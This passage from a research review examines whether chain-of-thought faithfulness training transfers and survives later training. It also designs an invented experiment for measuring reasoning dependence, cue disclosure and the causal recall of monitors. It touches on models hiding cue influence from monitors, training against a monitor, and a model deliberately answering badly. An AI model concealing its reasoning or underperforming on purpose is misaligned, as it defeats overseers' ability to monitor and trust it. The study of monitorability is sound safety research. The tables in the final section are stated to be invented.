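CASE seems to carry over very well to new tasks. Wang and colleagues trained three models on ARC-Challenge and tested them on OpenBookQA, another set of science questions. They also trained them on the true-or-false questions of StrategyQA and tested them on ARC-Easy, which is multiple choice. Averaged over these six settings, the combined faithfulness score was 0.650 with CASE and 0.366 for the untreated models. The other fine-tuning methods did no better than no treatment, with 0.365 for FRODO, 0.328 for *FoCus* and 0.310 for Tanneru and colleagues' method. (One of the *FoCus* scores, 0.332, doesn't match its four components, which give 0.540. Correcting it raises the *FoCus* average to 0.363, still just below the untreated models.)

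However, CASE is the only one of these methods that hides the question when the model answers. Both test sets are multiple choice, where the mask hides the whole question regardless of what the model has learned. The separate tests of the mask on ARC-Easy make it possible to estimate its share:

| Combined score on ARC-Easy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
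| Untreated | 0.165 | 0.279 | 0.401 |
| Mask only | 0.627 | 0.580 | 0.647 |
| Mask, with training on StrategyQA | 0.614 | 0.626 | 0.696 |
| Mask, with training on ARC-Easy | 0.646 | 0.637 | 0.674 |

On average, the mask alone accounts for about 92% of the rise in score from the untreated models to the models trained on StrategyQA. The training raised the score slightly further for Qwen and DeepSeek and lowered it slightly for Llama. Wang and colleagues report no mask-only results on OpenBookQA, so the same estimate can't be made there.

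The DeepSeek model's results are the best evidence that some of the training carried over. With the mask on, training on StrategyQA raised its accuracy on ARC-Easy from 80.8% to 85.2%. Swapping the reasoning changed 96.8% of its answers, up from 91.0%, and swapping the question changed 2.6%, down from 6.4%. But Llama's accuracy fell from 93.4% to 91.2%.

FRODO's average combines results that differ widely between models. With Llama, it beat the untreated model in both transfers, scoring 0.589 against 0.366 on OpenBookQA. With the other two models, it did worse than the untreated model in every transfer. Qwen trained with FRODO on StrategyQA had 67.4% accuracy on ARC-Easy, compared with 96.4% untreated, and swapping the question changed 90% of its answers. FRODO uses a separate model to give the answer, and a model trained only on true-or-false questions may struggle to choose among four options.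 The result may therefore reflect the change of format more than whether the model follows its reasoning.

### Training on one measure and testing with others

A model that really depends more on its reasoning should also score better on measures that its training didn't use. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, tested this with a procedure called FaithMATE. (This is a different group from the one behind *FACT-E*.) It works as follows:

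1. A model writes several pieces of reasoning for each question.
2. A program scores them with one measure of faithfulness.
3. The model trains on the highest-scoring piece, either by supervised fine-tuning or by preference optimisation with the lowest-scoring piece as the bad example.
4. The researchers score the trained model with all the measures.

If $f_i$ is the measure used in training and $f_j$ is another measure, the gain that carries over is

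$$\delta_{ij} = f_j(\text{after training on } f_i) - f_j(\text{before training}).$$

The measures are either contextual or parametric. Contextual measures change the text, and include early answering, filler tokens, planted mistakes and paraphrasing. The parametric measure is Tutek and colleagues' unlearning test, scored here by the share of reasoning steps that change the answer when erased. The experiments tested three models with four to eight billion parameters on OpenBookQA and LogiQA.

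Gains usually carried over between the contextual and unlearning measures. Training on a contextual measure raised the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases. Training on the unlearning measure raised contextual scores in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA. Sun and colleagues conclude that the relationship is asymmetric and that the unlearning measure is the more reliable training target.

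The counts barely support this, since they are nearly equal in the two directions, at 83% and 85%. The 85% also leaves out Llama's fine-tuning results on LogiQA, which the 83% includes. The sizes of the gains support the conclusion better. Training on unlearning gave 83% of the improvement that direct training gave in early answering, and 86% in filler tokens. In the other direction, the result depended heavily on which measure was used for training. On LogiQA, training on filler tokens gave 79% of the direct improvement in unlearning, but training on early answering gave only 23%. All these improvements are small. Even direct training raised the share of steps that mattered in the unlearning test by only about five percentage points on OpenBookQA and three on LogiQA.

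Within the contextual family, training on one measure improved another in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA, where chance would give about half. The clearest conflict was that training on planted mistakes worsened the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. A likely reason is that such training can make a model more sensitive to any change in its reasoning, including rewording that should make no difference. This isn't inevitable, because Akter and colleagues' training also made answers more stable under paraphrase. It penalised an unchanged answer only when the edit broke the logic.

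Sun and colleagues also combined models by adding the weight changes from two training runs. For Llama on OpenBookQA, the early-answering score was 0.121 before training, 0.148 after training on early answering, 0.167 after training on filler tokens, and 0.376 when the two changes were combined. Part of this increase may come from the larger overall change to the weights, and not only from combining complementary skills. The paraphrasing score was worse than the original model's in all six combinations they tried.

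Greater confidence could explain some of the shared gains. The contextual scores measure how far the probability of the model's answer falls, and that probability can fall further when the model starts out more confident. On OpenBookQA, accuracy rose by six to eight points on average, so confidence probably rose too. But gains also carried over on LogiQA, where accuracy hardly changed, so greater confidence probably doesn't explain all of them.

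Jingyi Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), includes FaithMATE as a chapter and presents it as a way to examine how reliable the measures are. The FaithMATE paper claims only to show how far the measures agree, which is a weaker claim because measures can agree and all be wrong. The study left out tests of whether reasoning mentions a cue, so it offers no evidence on whether training for dependence improves disclosure.

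### Training that comes afterwards

Developers usually keep training a model after applying one method, so it also matters whether faithfulness survives the later training. For example, they often train reasoning models to use fewer tokens, which saves money and time. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied three ways to do this. One cuts off responses at a fixed length during training, another puts a target length in the prompt, and the third rewards a response for being shorter than other attempts at the same problem. They trained three reasoning models with four to eight billion parameters on competition maths, in 15 settings in all.

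Their measure of faithfulness resembles the simulator in Counterfactual Simulation Training. Other models predict the answer to a related question, with and without reading the reasoning. If their accuracy is $a_{\text{with}}$ and $a_{\text{without}}$, the score is the share of possible improvement that the reasoning provides:

$$\frac{a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}}{1 - a_{\text{without}}}.$$

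The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, mainly because the models' answers became less consistent across attempts at the same question. The change in score correlated more strongly with the change in consistency (0.87) than with the change in length (0.46). The researchers estimated that lower consistency explained more than half of the loss in 8 of the 11 settings.

In one task, the model predicts from a short description whether a patient has diabetes. Before the extra training, Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and no for 99% of the rest. In its reasoning, it named glucose as the deciding factor. After training with a target length, it answered yes in 91% of attempts for diabetic levels, about half for prediabetic levels and a quarter for normal ones. It still described glucose as the main factor, but the score fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

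The answers may still have depended on the reasoning. A model's answers would also be hard to predict if it reasoned differently on each attempt but always followed its reasoning. Shorter reasoning was not always worse. The reward for being shorter than other attempts cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and raised its score from 29.8% to 33.1%.

Shortening the reasoning reduced disclosure less. When the prompt revealed what the user wanted to hear, monitors detected the influence of that cue about as well in reasoning that was up to 70% shorter. Detection also fell little for most models on medical questions with a misleading cue, such as a claim that most colleagues favour one answer. At the shortest target length, however, the detection score fell by more than 0.2 in all three models, including a drop from 0.87 to 0.62 in Qwen3-4B. Some of the shortened reasoning no longer mentioned the cue,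 and some presented it as confirming a clinical argument, which gives a monitor little reason to suspect that the cue decided the answer.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues started from ordinary reasoning models, so their results don't show whether a habit learned through faithfulness training would survive pressure for brevity. A habit learned through Counterfactual Simulation Training with rewriting might be fairly safe, because that method didn't lengthen the reasoning, but the pressure could remove what the version with reinforcement learning alone had added.

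Turpin and colleagues' model kept reporting the influence of cues through later training, but that training did not reward or penalize the length of its reasoning.

### Combinations still to try

So far, gains in disclosure have carried over to similar cues and new subjects, and in one case to hints that training never included. Gains in dependence have usually carried over between measures, but only by small amounts and only on multiple-choice questions. The unlearning measure is hard to extend to maths or code because erasing a number or operator would disturb many unrelated calculations.

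The largest gap in the evidence is whether gains in disclosure carry over to dependence, or vice versa. Jia and colleagues measured both and found them better with the CoT gradient than with ordinary training. There are no comparable tests of whether rewarding disclosure directly makes the answer depend more on the reasoning. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether CASE makes a model more likely to mention a cue. Their transfer experiments also always kept the mask on, so it remains unclear how much the changes to the model's weights make it follow reasoning in general.

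This evidence also doesn't cover long tasks in which a model uses tools and takes many steps. Lewis-Lim and colleagues considered a benchmark where models pursue hidden goals during such tasks, but even models with 32 billion parameters couldn't complete the tasks reliably enough to be tested.

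## An experiment that could show a new method works

Published evaluations often leave out a comparison that would change how to interpret their results. Swaroop and colleagues, for example, didn't train a model on their preferred reasoning alone, and Wang and colleagues didn't run their transfer tests without the mask. One experiment could include all of these comparisons.

Suppose a group has developed a method similar to CASE. The method fine-tunes an eight-billion-parameter model with an extra loss term that penalises answers that don't follow from the reasoning, and it hides the question when the model answers. All results below for this method and the methods compared with it are invented.

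### The models to compare

The experiment needs five versions of the same model:

- The untreated model.
- A same-data model, fine-tuned on the same questions, reasoning and answers for the same number of steps, but without the extra loss term.
- A prompted model, which is the untreated model with the best prompt the group can find for making it follow and explain its reasoning.
- A masked model, which is the untreated model with the question hidden when it answers.
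- The new method, tested once with the mask on and once with it off.

The same-data model matters most because fine-tuning can change a model in ways unrelated to the extra term. Pachocki and colleagues found that training on text written by models can make a model better at controlling what its reasoning shows. Quirks in the training data can also change a model. In the data that Fu, Li and colleagues built to train models for disclosure, the correct answer to all 500 logic questions was "True", and the cue always suggested that answer. A model could learn from such data to say "True" more often, and a same-data model would learn to do the same.

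Both trained versions should also get equal amounts of training and tuning, which Fu, Li and colleagues' three recipes did not.

Including a model whose reasoning is known to be worse would also help, because tests that can't distinguish it from the original model are unlikely to detect an improvement either. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tested a reward for informative reasoning on three such models. Their reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one through compression, in another through training against a monitor, and in the third through fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three.

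### Questions with and without a need for reasoning

The group needs 500 questions that the model can answer only by writing out its reasoning and 500 that it can answer directly. To sort them, the group asks the untreated model each question ten times with written reasoning and ten times without. A question counts as needing reasoning if the model answers correctly at least eight times with reasoning and at most three times without. It counts as not needing reasoning if the model answers correctly at least eight times in each condition. The sorting holds only for this model, so the group has to repeat it for any other.

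Questions that don't need reasoning are the harder test of the method. The ones that need it are mainly useful for checking whether the method damages reasoning that already worked.

### Testing both links

To test the link from instruction to reasoning, the group changes one relevant number in the question and lets the model reason again. If 625126 + 542611 becomes 625126 + 542711, the hundreds step should change from 1 + 6 to 1 + 7, and the other steps should stay the same. Changing something irrelevant, such as the role the model plays, should not change any of the sums.

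To test the link from reasoning to answer, the group puts the model's reasoning for 542711 below the original question. The model must immediately choose from four options that include both totals. The answer came from the reasoning if the model chooses 1167837, and from the question if it chooses 1167737, so one conflict tests both the indirect and the direct path. Because the model wrote all of the reasoning itself, no step contradicts the one before it, so the model is less likely to treat the text as damaged, as in Kang and colleagues' experiments.

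A model could do well on this test by accepting any text it is given. The group therefore also inserts a wrong step, labelled as output from a calculator, in the middle of the model's reasoning and lets the model continue. The result is good if the model openly corrects the step, and bad if it gives a wrong answer based on it.

The new method trains on altered steps, so the group keeps the filler-token test out of training. The results of FaithMATE show why a held-out measure is needed, since a higher score on one measure can reflect quite different changes in the reasoning. Sun and colleagues found that gains shared by several text-based measures usually came from better agreement between reasoning and answer, while gains on a single measure mostly came from less justification after the fact. Gains on the unlearning measure came from reasoning that stated the relevant facts more explicitly.

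These are the invented results for the 500 questions that don't need reasoning:

| Model | Accuracy | Answer matched the swapped reasoning | Answer matched the question | Answer changed when dots replaced the reasoning | Followed a planted error to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 91% | 41% | 55% | 12% | 15% |
| Same data | 92% | 46% | 50% | 13% | 17% |
| Prompted | 91% | 43% | 53% | 12% | 14% |
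| Masked | 88% | 88% | 4% | 66% | 16% |
| New method, mask off | 92% | 52% | 44% | 19% | 18% |
| New method, mask on | 92% | 92% | 3% | 69% | 18% |

The untreated model scores 41%, and the new method with its mask on scores 92%. Reporting only these two results would hide the mask's contribution, since the mask alone reaches 88%. With the mask off, the new method scores 52%, eleven points above the untreated model. The same-data model is five points above the untreated model, which leaves six points for the extra loss term.

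### Is six points more than chance?

Six points of 500 questions is 30 questions. The new method with its mask off followed the swapped reasoning on 260 questions, and the same-data model on 230. Since both answered the same questions, the group can compare them one by one:

| | Same-data model followed the reasoning | Same-data model did not |
|---|---|---|
| New method followed the reasoning | 200 | 60 |
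| New method did not | 30 | 210 |

McNemar's test compares the 60 questions that changed one way with the 30 that changed the other. The test statistic is

$$\frac{(60-30)^2}{60+30} = \frac{900}{90} = 10,$$

which gives a p-value of about 0.002. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 2.3 to 9.7 points. A test that treated the two sets of answers as unrelated would give a p-value of about 0.06 for the same percentages, because it would ignore how often the models agree.

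The p-value depends on the number of disagreements as well as the gain. If the models had disagreed on 270 questions, with the new method right on 150 and wrong on 120, the gain would still be 30 questions, but the p-value would be about 0.07. Random variation between runs adds disagreements, so it is worth averaging several attempts at each question, or at least measuring how many answers change when the same model is rerun with the same settings.

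The group should name this comparison as the main one before it sees the results. If it instead treats the comparisons with all four rivals as equally important, a common correction is to divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by four. The result still passes this stricter threshold, which with 90 disagreements requires a gain of at least 24 questions, or just under five points.

A low p-value shows that these two trained models differ, but training them again might give a different result. Fu, Li and colleagues repeated their evaluation with four random seeds but trained with only one. The group should train both the same-data model and the new method's model at least three times and report every run.

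### Cue use and disclosure

The cue tests need their own questions to measure how often a cue changes the answer and how often that influence is disclosed in the reasoning. The training cues are opinions, such as a professor's view that the answer is B. For testing only, the group uses a different type of cue, leaked answer keys, such as a line of metadata that marks B as correct. All test cues point to wrong answers.

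The share of answers that agree with a cue overstates the cue's influence. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), 95 of 100 answers agreed with the cue, but the model had given 37 of those answers without it, so the cue changed only 58. The cue also sharply reduced the number of reasoning steps that affected the answer, even where the model had already agreed with it. The group should therefore run its swap test on prompts with cues as well as on plain ones.

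A better measure of cue use is how often the model gives the cued answer with the cue minus how often it does so without the cue. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) used this difference and found that it varied widely between models and wasn't always positive. The researchers fine-tuned their models to use hints before studying them. If a cue doesn't change the untreated model's answers, there is no influence for its reasoning to reveal.

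The difference is also easy to misjudge from a few attempts. When a cue has no effect at all, chance alone will make the difference positive for about half the questions. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, describe a remedy that uses 30 attempts at each question with the cue and 30 without:

1. Split both sets at random into 18 attempts for choosing questions and 12 for scoring them.
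2. Keep a question if the difference in the first part is more than 1.96 times its standard error.
3. Calculate the score from the second part only, and leave the question out if the difference there isn't positive.

If the model gives the cued answer twice in 18 attempts without the cue, it must give that answer at least seven times with the cue for the question to pass. Using the same attempts for both steps would favour questions where chance had exaggerated the effect.

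The filter changed one of OpenAI's own conclusions. In a test where a model had a reason to answer badly on purpose, the detection score without the filter seemed to fall late in reinforcement learning, as if the model had learned to hide what it was doing. The fall was noise, because the model had mostly stopped answering badly on purpose. With the filter, fewer than 10% of the questions qualified from about step 600 onwards, too few to report a score.

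To compare two models fairly, the group has to score them on questions that pass the filter for both, as Fu, Li and colleagues did with a looser filter. But a method that makes a model ignore cues will leave few such questions, so the group should report cue use on all questions and the number that passed. It should count invalid answers separately, because dropping them can change the rates even when the same rule applies to every model.

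A monitor that checks for disclosure needs a strict definition of what counts. On medical questions, Lewis-Lim and colleagues used a monitor that could return four verdicts: the cue influenced the answer, the model mentioned the cue only at the end to check an answer it had already reached, the model mentioned the cue but answered differently, or the model didn't mention the cue. Only the first counted as a detection.

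The choice of score also matters. Suppose a monitor detects 80% of cue-driven answers and correctly clears 90% of the others. Its F1, a common score that combines the share of real cases detected with the share of alarms that are right, is 0.84 if cues drive half the answers but 0.43 if they drive 5%. Its balanced detection score is 0.85 in both cases. *CoT monitorability* (2026), a blog post, recommends such a score because it separates how well a monitor detects a behaviour from how often the behaviour occurs. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the 2025 OpenAI paper behind much of this work, uses the square of the balanced score, which gives a monitor that guesses at random 0.25. The paper also found that scores tend to rise with the length of the reasoning, so the group should report length for every model.

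### Bounds on causal recall

Suppose a leaked answer key raises the share of cued answers from 10% to 40%, both in the same-data model and with the new method. The monitor flags 60% of the cued answers from the same-data model and 70% of those from the new method. Some of the flagged answers would have been the same without the cue, so the ten-point difference may not be an improvement.

The group wants to know the monitor's causal recall, the share of cue-caused answers that it flags. The group can't calculate this directly, because it can't run the same attempt both with and without the cue. Fu, Li and colleagues therefore worked out the lowest and highest values that fit the observed rates. Guan, Xie and Baker at OpenAI independently derived equivalent bounds in an October 2026 research note.

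In 100 attempts with the cue, the same-data model gives the cued answer 40 times, and the monitor flags 24 of those answers. Without the cue, about 10 attempts in 100 would give that answer, so the cue caused at least 30 of the 40. The monitor's recall on those 30 is between 0.47 and 0.80. It is 0.80 (24/30) if all 24 flags fall on answers the cue caused, and 0.47 (14/30) if 10 of the flags fall on the answers that would have occurred anyway.

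In general, let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the rates of the cued answer without and with the cue, and let $t$ be the share of cued answers that the monitor flags. The smallest possible share of cue-caused answers among them is

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1},$$

and the causal recall $r$ lies in the range

$$\max\left\{0, \frac{t + R - 1}{R}\right\} \;\leq\; r \;\leq\; \min\left\{1, \frac{t}{R}\right\}.$$

Here R is 0.75. The cue might also steer the model away from the cued answer in some attempts. In that case it caused more than 30 of the 40, but the recall still lies within these bounds.

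With the new method, the monitor flags 28 of the 40 answers, and the range becomes 0.60 to 0.93, which overlaps the earlier range between 0.60 and 0.80. The true recall could have risen by as much as 47 points, but it could also have fallen from 0.80 to 0.60, so the results don't establish an improvement. More attempts would make the rates more precise but wouldn't remove the overlap. The ranges would separate only if the monitor flagged more than 85% of the cued answers.

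Choosing a better cue would help more. If the group uses cues that suggest wrong options the model gives only 2% of the time without a cue, and the cues still raise this to 40%, R is 0.95. The ranges are then 0.58 to 0.63 for the same-data model and 0.68 to 0.74 for the new method, so they no longer overlap, although the monitor flags the same 60% and 70% as before. If the model never gives the suggested answer without the cue, each range shrinks to a single value. Cues that suggest the right answer work poorly here because the model often gives that answer anyway.

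Causal recall covers only influence that changed the answer. In an example from Fu, Li and colleagues, a model uses a correct hint 80% of the time and would get the answer right without it 25% of the time, independently of whether it uses the hint. In 100 attempts, it uses the hint 80 times but would have been right anyway in 20 of those, so the hint caused 60 right answers. Reasoning that mentions the hint in the 20 it would have got right anyway is honest but doesn't count towards recall.

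The two bounds can also move in opposite directions, so reporting only the upper one can make a method look like a clear success. Fu, Li and colleagues multiply each bound by the share of other answers that the monitor correctly clears, which gives an upper-bound and a lower-bound score. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with on-policy self-distillation and tested it on logic questions with answer cues, using GPT-OSS-120B as the monitor. The upper-bound score rose from 52.25 to 64.70, while the lower-bound score fell from 37.84 to 31.62.

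This can happen when a cue loses some of its influence. If training reduced the rate of the cued answer in the invented example from 40% to 20%, R would fall to 0.5. With 60% of the answers still flagged, the range would widen from 0.47–0.80 to 0.20–1.00. The upper bound would rise even though disclosure had not increased. The model would be harder to sway, which is a good result, but it counts as a change in cue use, not in disclosure.

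### What different results would mean

The patterns in this table compare the new method with the same-data model unless they name another one.

| Pattern of results | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| With the mask off, answers follow swapped reasoning more often, the held-out measure rises, and the model still corrects planted errors | The answer depends more on the reasoning |
| The ranges for causal recall separate, but the swap test and cue use don't change | Disclosure only: the model reports influences better but gets its answers as before |
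| Answers follow swapped reasoning more often, and also follow planted errors more often | The model obeys whatever text it is given |
| Scores rise with the mask on, but the masked model scores about as well and the gain disappears with the mask off | The gain is built into the measure |
| The new method beats the untreated model but not the same-data model | The gain comes from the data and not from the extra loss term |
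| Cued answers become rarer, but the monitor flags the same share of them | The model resists cues better, with no sign of better disclosure |
| Disclosure improves for professors' opinions but not for leaked answer keys | The model has learned to report one kind of cue |
| Answers follow the reasoning more often, but the steps respond less to changed numbers in the question | The method has strengthened one link and weakened the other |

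The invented method mostly fits the first row. Its training added six points on the swap test and six on the held-out measure, while the share of planted errors that the model followed rose by only one point, from 17% to 18%. Most of the rise with the mask on fits the fourth row. The group can't yet tell whether disclosure improved or stayed the same, and its best next step would be to repeat the cue test with wrong options that the model almost never picks without the cue.
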